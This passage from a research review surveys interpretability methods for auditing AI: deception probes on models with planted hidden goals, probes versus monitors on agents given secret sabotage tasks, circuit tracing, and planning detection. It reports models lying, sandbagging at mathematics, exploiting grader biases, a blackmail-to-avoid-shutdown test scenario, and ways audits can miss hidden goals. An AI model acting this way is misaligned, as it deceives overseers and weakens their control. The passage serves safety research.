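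Part of the drop came from the thresholds. The Apollo-style probe still ranked the answers better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.75, but the threshold set on ordinary chat didn't suit them. The training itself seems to have made the "Did you lie?" probe less accurate. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 when the researchers gave the gender secret in a prompt to a model without that training. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but can't yet support a confident claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal".

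The best results so far come from searching for known falsehoods. FAR.AI had argued in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that finding out how well probes generalise would require much larger and more varied datasets. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI built one with 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In nearly all of them, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so labelling doesn't require guessing what a particular model believes. Their most powerful probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

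The researchers tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something harmful. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On SHADE-Arena, one of two collections of such tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions. On the other, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

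The difference in recall was larger than these small differences in AUROC. For the agent based on Qwen3.5-397B, at a false-positive rate of 1%, one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 did. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data. The probes did much worse on the smallest models, which suggests that model size contributed to the failures on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

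The comparison favours the probes in one way, because the competing monitors could not see the agents' reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld it because they expect written reasoning to become less reliable. They also set each detector's threshold on the test data. On BashArena they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs. An investigator who doesn't know what to look for may not think of the right question. The agents were also following instructions to sabotage, so the tests again don't show how the probes would do on a model that deceives for reasons of its own.

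A second set of tests checked whether probes can detect a lie that no reader could find in the text. Two models with different planted goals both deny having a goal that only one of them has, so the transcripts look alike but only one model is lying. A probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with planted goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the AUROC was above 0.9 for five, just over 0.8 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics.

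But a much simpler method did equally well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The results are good evidence that these models carry information about their own lies, but weaker evidence that extracting it requires a probe. Training a model against a probe can weaken the probe's signal, although FAR.AI argues in its essay that ordinary reinforcement learning puts less pressure on internal representations than on outputs.

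The eighth model shows a limit that better training data may not remove. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate when a business customer asked about the goal, but only 2% when a free user asked. The researchers suggest that the model "believes" in its hidden goal only in the situations that activate it. The model that underperformed at mathematics fits this explanation, since the AUROC for its denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. An auditor who questions a model in a situation that doesn't activate its hidden goal could therefore get a denial that is false about the model as a whole but produces no internal sign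 of lying for a probe to detect.

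## Circuit discovery: how completely a behaviour can be traced

Circuit discovery tries to trace the computation that leads from a prompt to the model's answer. A probe, by contrast, can distinguish lies from honest answers without showing how the model produced the lie. Researchers have traced a few simple behaviours in nearly full detail in small, specially trained models. In ordinary chat models, they have found parts of the mechanisms behind refusing and lying, mostly when the answer is a single word or letter.

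### How researchers find a circuit

Circuit discovery starts with a behaviour that researchers can score and a change to the input that alters it. In Wang and colleagues' name task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives someone a drink. The score is how much more likely the model is to answer "Mary" than "John". One possible change is to have Mary give the drink, which makes "John" the right answer.

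The researchers run the model on both prompts and patch activations from one run into the other. Suppose the preference is 3.5 on the first prompt and −3.5 on the second. If copying one attention head's output from the second run into the first lowers the preference from 3.5 to 2.1, that head accounts for 1.4 points, or 20%, of the 7-point difference between the runs.

Testing every component this way takes one run per component. A shortcut called attribution patching multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to small changes in that activation. This estimates the effect of every component from two runs and one backward calculation, but the estimate can be wrong when the score doesn't change in proportion to the activation. Researchers then prune the network, keeping only the components or connections with large effects, and test what remains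 for faithfulness and completeness.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. One group of heads detects that "John" occurs twice. Another group passes this information to the end of the sentence, which steers the name movers away from "John", so they attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Most of the other heads help to detect the repetition, make the answer less likely or serve as backups. The circuit leaves out the neuron steps, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in each layer. Wang and colleagues let these run normally while they tested the heads, so the circuit explains how information moves between words but not what the neurons do with it.

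The contrast also limits what patching can find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give an example in which a model has to continue a line of Python differently depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair differ in the variable's type but share its name. Swapping activations between them never changes the name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the prompt. Patching between a lie and an honest answer about the same subject would similarly miss anything the model computes in both cases, such as what the listener already believes.

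### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) included the neuron steps by training a more readable replacement for them. The replacement is made of features like those of a sparse autoencoder and predicts the neurons' output. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, which makes the circuits much simpler. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, had 30 million features.

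The replacement is not accurate enough to use by itself. The best one for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a test that left out tokens that were easy for the original to predict. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error terms to correct for the difference between the real and predicted neuron outputs. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

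An attribution graph shows how the corrected replacement computes one output token. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) · *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a* is how active the source is and *w* is the weight connecting the two. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. If a "Texas" feature receives 6 from "Dallas" features, 1 from "state" features and 2 from error terms, its input is 9, and 22% of it has no explanation. Error terms have no incoming edges, so the trail ends there.

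The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves 80% of the behaviour explained, but often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain. Researchers then group similar features by hand to make a readable diagram.

The graph only suggests how the original model works, so researchers check it by intervening in that model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore uses an intermediate step for the state. But the graph also contained direct connections from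 "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some features will respond as the graph predicts. They consider changes in the model's answer the most important evidence. Such a change shows that the altered features matter, though other features may matter too.

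Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers warn that an audit using this method could well miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

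In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire tested the method on a behaviour that other researchers had already traced. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that, for any starting year, make the years after it more likely and the years before it less likely. Goodfire's graph also contained features that respond to larger numbers, which supports the method. But the most influential feature for one of the likely answers favoured high numbers regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. The replacement may therefore divide up a mechanism differently from the model's own neurons.

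Researchers usually name a feature from the texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes, but features with similar descriptions can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) distinguishes such features by also examining the features that each one feeds into. In one example, two features for "green" were active when Claude was asked the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature mostly fed into features for writing colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question asked for green's code.

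The researchers then put together 10 groups of three to five lookalike features, in which one feature per group affected the answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates in each group. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5. With only the activating texts, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the promoted tokens and the downstream features improved the score to 0.355. The gain is modest and the test was small, but the first score is a reason to be cautious about diagrams whose labels rest on activating texts alone.

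The same method also helped with a test scenario where an AI can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, which Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to do. Of several features related to desperation, only one led to features for acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one of them that made the model blackmail when amplified.

### Models trained to have simple circuits

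Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the tangle by training models with very few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with dense networks and removed more connections as training went on, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. When each neuron has so few connections, the model can't easily spread a computation across thousands of neurons, which pushes it to keep different computations separate.

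The models were small and trained only on Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well overall.

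The quotation-mark circuit has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one. The circuit does this in two steps:

1. At the opening quote, one neuron becomes active for either kind of quote. A second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value makes a double quote more likely, and a negative value a single quote.

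If the first signal is 1 at the opening quote and 0 everywhere else, the head attends mainly to that quote, however many words come in between. The second signal then arrives as roughly +1 or −1 and determines the choice. The circuit contains no unexplained error terms. However, this circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network, and some of the nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, so the explanation covers the task but not everything these components do.

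Gao and colleagues also tested this circuit more strictly than usual. They replaced each deleted node's activation with its average over the whole pretraining distribution, meaning all the kinds of code the model was trained on. The deleted nodes therefore could not supply information that all the task's prompts share, such as the fact that a string is open. Deleting the circuit from the full model badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

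The researchers still don't consider their circuits fully faithful, because averaging removes variation the model may depend on. In early attempts, even one part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test, was much harder to pass.

A second circuit provides a different kind of evidence, because researchers used it to predict the model's mistakes. To close a list in Python, the model has to determine whether it is inside one pair of brackets or two. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as the list gets longer. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. The full network did fail, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence that the researchers understand the model's mechanism than a high faithfulness score, since many circuits with good scores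 fail to reproduce the model's errors.

The researchers interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took about a day, and they only partly explained the circuit for the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. The bracket circuit was harder to isolate, with 283 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. OpenAI acknowledges in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

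The method is hard to use on large models, mainly because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because modern chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't efficiently skip scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. They also found it difficult to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Circuits for complex behaviour would in any case be enormous at this level of detail.

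The researchers couldn't simply delete most of an existing model's weights, so they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, it became much more likely to write the other type. A second example, about where a line of code needs a colon, worked less well. Both models had only four layers.

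Gao and colleagues suggest that developers could save computing power by training such a bridged model only on a narrow set of important situations, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. This would apply whole-model methods to a targeted problem, though someone would first have to choose the situations. A sparse model trained on familiar examples of deception might not copy the computation behind unfamiliar ones.

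### When a refusal spoils the answer

Some traced behaviours are relevant to safety. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a preliminary study of harm pressure, the effect that one of the harder test sets for deception probes is based on. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user stated a harmful purpose before asking.

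The model might have been misleading the user on purpose. The researchers first checked whether it still recognised the right answer, using a feature that is normally active on correct options. Under harm pressure, this feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases. They then examined the attention heads that usually pick out the correct option and carry its letter forward. Under harm pressure, these heads often attended to the wrong option, so the error arose there and not in a later step that reversed a correct choice.

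How much a head attends to an option depends on pairs of features, one at the option and one where the model prepares its answer. Normally, a "correct answer" feature and a "need an answer" feature combine to raise attention to the right option. Under harm pressure, a harm-detection feature and one the researchers call "refuse and redirect" combine to lower that attention. If the first pair adds 3 to the right option's score and the second subtracts 4, the total is −1, and the head attends more to a wrong option with a score of 0.

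Subtracting the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%, which is good evidence that the feature is involved. Adding the harm-detection feature to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but suppressing it on the correct option did not reliably fix the answers. Harm detection may be spread over many layers and features. The unexplained error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers had not worked out.

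The traced mechanism looks more like a refusal interfering with an answer than like a plan to deceive. The model scored 48.1%, about what guessing would give, whereas a model that always tried to give a harmful user the wrong answer would score close to 0%. That average could still include deliberate errors on some questions. Before its chat training, the model was unaffected by harm pressure, but the researchers don't know which part of the later training caused the effect. The distinction between refusal and deception matters to an auditor, and neither the answers nor a probe's score would have revealed it.

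Lindsey and colleagues traced another safety problem in a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit the known biases of an automated grader. One bias was to give higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. When someone asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed only a weak path to this answer from features about the grader's biases, and stronger paths directly from ordinary cooking features. Yet subtracting the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". The model had apparently learned both a general strategy of exploiting the grader's biases and a direct association between cooking and chocolate. An investigator who found only one of these could have mistaken it for the whole explanation.

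A graph can also suggest that a computation is missing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude claiming to have calculated the cosine of a large number, though the researchers found no trace of the calculation. This is consistent with Claude having made up the answer, but the method leaves part of the computation in error terms, so the researchers can't rule out a calculation that it missed.

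### Judging truth and deciding to lie

If a model first computes what is true and only later determines whether to output it, a detector could compare the two steps. A commenter on *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* cited *Interpretability of LLM Deception* as evidence that the steps are separate. That paper covers 20 chat models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that were instructed to lie. Their activations went through three stages, and patching traced the lies to a small set of layers and attention heads in the third stage.

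*Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs* describes three stages in Llama-2-7b. The model judged simple scientific statements, such as ones about the age of the Earth, after an instruction to answer either honestly or "in a lying manner". First, around layers 8 and 9, the activations for the two instructions separated. Then, around layers 13 and 14, true statements separated from false ones under both instructions. The direction from true to false was initially the same for both, but finally, by about layer 19, the two directions were nearly opposite. The model seems to work out the right answer and then reverse it. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the directions stayed parallel through the last layer, and that model did not lie when told to, at least with the one prompt tested.

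Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, traced the process further in Llama-3.1-8B. They told the model to lie about facts such as the capital of Australia. A few formatting tokens between the question and the answer mark the start of the model's turn. The researchers converted the activations at these tokens into word predictions and found candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" before the model had written anything. They then blocked attention at different layers and found that information about the subject of the question reaches the formatting tokens around layer 10, and the instruction to lie reaches them around layers 11 and 12. The result passes to the position that produces the answer around layer 13.

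When the model was told to lie, setting 12 of its 1,024 attention heads to zero made it answer truthfully almost as often as it did without that instruction. Huan and colleagues chose these heads one after another for their effect on lying. They report that their interventions preserved performance on standard benchmarks, which makes general damage to the model less likely. But the heads could also be needed for following unusual instructions, including harmless ones such as playing a character.

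Instructed lies make the separation easy to find because answering "true" when the truth is "false" practically requires a model to work out the answer and then reverse it. Some models' responses also read as if the task were a joke. Llama-2-7b added "wink wink" to its false answers, and the 70-billion-parameter version sometimes produced a statement that it was being sarcastic, followed by the right answer. A commenter on the three-stage study noted that true and false statements separate along a different direction when they contain a negation, so even the first half of the mechanism may differ between sentences.

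In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models in five situations where deception would be advantageous, such as selling a car with hidden defects or negotiating with an invented job offer, without telling them to lie. To find out when a model becomes committed to deceiving, they cut off its written reasoning after a given sentence, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. A sentence counts as a point of commitment if it raises the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points. For example, a sentence that raises the share from 20% (10 of 50) to 70% (35 of 50) would count.

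The researchers then used attribution patching to look for the attention heads involved. In every model, they found that patching a set of fewer than 10% of the heads reduced commitment to deception. Patching a set chosen in one situation also reduced it in the others, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than most probes have provided. The set is also much larger than Huan's 12 heads, since 10% of 1,024 heads is about 100.

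It is less certain how much of this is deception, because the labels depend only on what the model did. A maze guide who is paid per instruction is labelled deceptive whenever the recommended move is not on a shortest path, but the model may have misread the maze. Bluffing is a normal part of the card game. The car sale is closer to ordinary deception, because the seller knows about the defects and hides them or plays them down.

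*The Secret Agenda* (2025) suggests that searching for such mechanisms by feature label can mislead investigators. In a game that led 38 models to lie strategically, features that automatic labelling had linked to deception failed both activation and steering tests. Patterns across many unlabelled features were more informative.

### From one answer to a long transcript

The best-explained behaviours in this research involve choosing a quotation mark, a name or the letter of an answer. An agent may misbehave over thousands of tokens, while it reads files, runs commands and revises its plans. According to Anthropic, understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work, while the reasoning of modern models runs to thousands of words.

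An attribution graph explains one output token. If each graph took an hour to read, a transcript of 5,000 tokens would take one person about two and a half years, working full time. It would be more sensible to pick perhaps ten tokens where the agent seems to change course. At the success rate Lindsey and colleagues reported, investigators could expect satisfying insight on two or three of the ten, but the number would probably be lower because longer prompts produce larger graphs. AI systems could do much of the reading, but the graphs would still contain the same error terms.

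Attention also becomes more important as the text gets longer, since an action may depend on something the agent read thousands of tokens earlier. The original attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to it. They would have missed the cause of the harm-pressure errors, which Anthropic's researchers found only with a later extension that breaks attention down into pairs of features.

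Merrill and Srivastava's resampling method could help investigators choose where to look. The traces they studied averaged 43 to 70 sentences, longer than anything in the circuit studies but still short for an agent. The method also often found no single sentence in a deceptive trace where an investigator could begin. The share of deceptive traces with a sharp point of commitment ranged from 58% in one model down to 16% in GPT-OSS-20B.

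## Finding planning inside networks

Here, a network counts as planning if it represents possible future states or actions and uses those representations to select its present action.

Reasoning models often write out their plans, where anyone can read them. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls a plan explicit if it is in the model's output and implicit if it is only in the activations. Inspecting activations matters most for implicit plans.

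A network can seem to plan when it is only following a learned habit. A chess network might attack two pieces with one knight because that pattern has usually worked, without representing any later move. Decoding the network's future outputs doesn't rule this out. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict the model's later outputs, but the model needs no plan to produce them.

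Researchers therefore have to decode a future step, change it inside the network, and check that the behaviour leading up to it changes to match. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". Removing its representation of "Austin" early on may stop it from writing "Austin", but it would probably still write "is". Hanna and Ameisen count a representation of a later word as planning only if it also shapes the words before it.

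*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) also counts a system as a planner only if it evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses "search" to mean generating several plans, comparing their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network could have a plan without searching in this sense, for instance by gradually improving a single route.

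### Future moves in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. The full engine uses a separate program to explore future positions, but the researchers tested only the network, which proposes a move after a single pass through 15 layers. The network treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so every square has its own activations.

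The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Each puzzle has one best line, consisting of Leela's first move, the opponent's reply and Leela's second move. The researchers guessed that Leela would store information about its second move on the square where the moved piece would land.

To test this, they altered each board slightly, choosing changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the later move had an average effect large enough to cut the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square had an average effect large enough to cut it only to about 37%.

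One attention head often carried information from that square back to the landing square of the current move. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention values, had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or below. A probe also predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that a future move influenced the present one, but the researchers knew which future move to look for because they had kept only puzzles that Leela solved. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that look-ahead along other lines would be hard to demonstrate without knowing those lines. They also didn't test whether Leela compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does, and that it can process information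 up to seven moves ahead, though this varied a lot with the position.

Even a correctly identified plan may not determine what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the right move but its final output did not. The look-ahead worked much as it did in solved puzzles, and a probe could still decode the later move with up to 79% accuracy. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

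An inspector who read only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move in every one of these cases. In a safety setting, the same mistake could cause a false alarm about a harmful plan the model was never going to carry out. The inspector could also miss a danger if the model computes a harmful plan that its caution normally overrides and something later weakens that caution.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

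In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied networks that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator to predict the results of their moves. The networks keep a grid of activations that matches the board and update it several times before each move.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, in which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. They took the labels from the agent's later moves in the same game. Other probes predicted the agent's own path. Each prediction used only the 32 numbers the network stored for one square in one layer, yet together the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. Probes trained on the raw board did far worse, so the probes trained on the network's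 numbers were not simply solving the puzzles themselves.

The researchers then tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the square where that route began. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits, and after edits that used random directions of similar size.

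| Edited layer | Agent's own path, probe directions | Agent's own path, random directions | Box route, probe directions | Box route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions clearly worked better, but the random ones succeeded surprisingly often in most conditions, and their success varied widely from one random probe to another. A crude disturbance can therefore sometimes produce the behaviour a researcher hopes for, so a successful edit is weak evidence without a comparison to random directions.

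The plans also improved when the agent had more time before acting. When Bush and colleagues made it wait for five moves, which gave it 15 extra updates, the decoded plan matched its later behaviour increasingly well. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point when its plans became easy to decode.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran stricter tests on a similar network, using standard difficult levels instead of specially designed ones. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the predicted direction, the box moved accordingly in 49% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they excluded obviously ruinous pushes and counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. A probe for the agent's own path also predicted fairly well, scoring 72 out of 100 for accuracy, but editing with it worked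 only 7% of the time.

When the researchers stopped enforcing a worse plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. So if steering removes a dangerous plan but leaves the agent's goal and ability to plan intact, the agent may find another way to reach that goal.

The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step carried a small penalty. Its decoded plan improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments. Making the agent wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to use the circles as extra time to plan.

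*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes were unnecessary. The network has 96 channels, each storing one number per square, and 59 of them directly represent future paths. For instance, one channel might have high values wherever a box will move right. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the path and erases it. If two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

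Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the difference arises because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but after the researchers made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

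This is one of the most detailed explanations of planning in any network, and the researchers found similar mechanisms in four others that they trained separately. It is incomplete because they couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. It also showed that the earlier probes had relied partly on channels that only correlated with the plan. The 2024 study had found no sign that the network compares whole plans by their value, though confidence in that conclusion was low. The competition between routes is a simple way of choosing, but it favours whichever route connects first and doesn't calculate which is shorter.

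### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

The study that traced the question about Dallas also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line.

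When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires. In 25 other poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end the line with that word in 70% of cases. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the researchers' dictionary may have lacked the right features.

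Three studies from 2026 looked for planning in open models and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They subtracted a model's average activations for lines with one rhyme from its average activations for lines with another, then added the difference at a single token, either the line break or the token before it. Steering Gemma 2 9B from "-ing" to "-ight" changed its output from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

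Maar and colleagues also checked whether models wrote the middle of a line to fit its ending. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. They concluded that implicit planning is universal in models with 1 billion or more parameters.

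Hanna and Ameisen studied the Qwen-3 family and found less planning. In a simple task, a model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To choose between "a" and "an", it had to anticipate the noun. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably got "an" right, and it did worse on "an" when the researchers switched off its features for the coming noun. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom used it to shape the rest of the line.

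*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that decoding can mislead, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models tested, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, which was about eight tokens away on average. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, because those models kept relying on the rhyming word in the first line.

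The route in Gemma was also easy to miss, because a search that tests one component at a time would not have found it. Patching single attention heads had no measurable effect, and patching the three heads that attended most to the rhyming word together had almost none. Patching the top five brought the new rhyme into 46% of completions.

The studies disagree partly because they use different tests for planning. If a model attends to the first line when it reaches the end of the second, editing the first line's last word will change the rhyme even without a plan. Maar and colleagues' claim therefore depends on their results from the middle of the line, where they counted anything above chance as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen looked for a mechanism by which the planned word influences the words before it. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, and their patching results for each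 large model come from five pairs of prompts. The studies make it likely that some models plan rhymes, but they don't show that all large models do so in the same way or at the same place.

### Plans that nobody has guessed

In all these cases, the researchers knew the task and what a plan for it would look like, such as a series of legal moves in chess, a route in Sokoban, or a rhyme in a couplet. In the two games, they also knew roughly where to look, because the networks keep separate activations for each square. An agent that manages a company's servers has no board to guide the search. It might leave an old account open because it expects to need the account after the next password change, and an inspector might never think to look for a plan involving accounts.

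The Sokoban method is flexible because researchers don't have to guess any particular route. Bush and colleagues only had to choose a vocabulary, namely directions on squares, and they took the labels from the agent's later behaviour. Researchers could similarly record which commands a software agent runs and train probes to predict them 100 steps ahead. This might reveal an unexpected combination of familiar commands.

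Using an agent's later actions as labels to train a probe would work much less well for rare plans. If an agent disables its monitoring in one run out of 100,000, collecting 100 examples would take about 10 million runs. A plan that the agent abandons, or will carry out only under conditions that haven't yet occurred, produces no label. Researchers could stage examples instead, but a probe trained on staged examples may fail on real ones, as many deception probes do.

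Methods that find features without labels are more promising. The rhyme study was a modest success, because the researchers found planning where they had expected improvisation. But they knew which output they wanted to explain and could trace backwards from it. An inspector trying to prevent harm has to start before the harmful output exists, when many features are active and nothing indicates which ones concern the future. For example, a feature for "rabbit" looks much the same whether the model is planning to write the word or has just read it.

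### Plans spread over many steps

The chess network chooses its move in one pass, and the Sokoban network carries its plan from step to step in a fixed set of activations. A reasoning model makes thousands of passes, linked by the text it writes, and picks each token partly at random. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that most methods for tracing mechanisms implicitly assume a single pass and do not carry over to reasoning models.

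The random choices make the test of decoding and editing much harder to run. After researchers edit an activation, the model often produces a completely different chain of thought, but it might have done so without the edit, so they have to compare many runs. Suppose an edit to a plan raises the chance of some later action from 20% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 complete runs with the edit and 290 without. If each run takes an hour, testing one edit at one step takes about 580 hours of computation.

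If researchers edit the written reasoning instead, the model may react oddly to text it would not have written itself. They can avoid this by resampling the reasoning, as Merrill and Srivastava did, to find the sentences that change the outcome. They could then use the usual tools to study the passes that produced those sentences, but according to Google DeepMind's team, how to pick the right passes without losing important information is an open problem.

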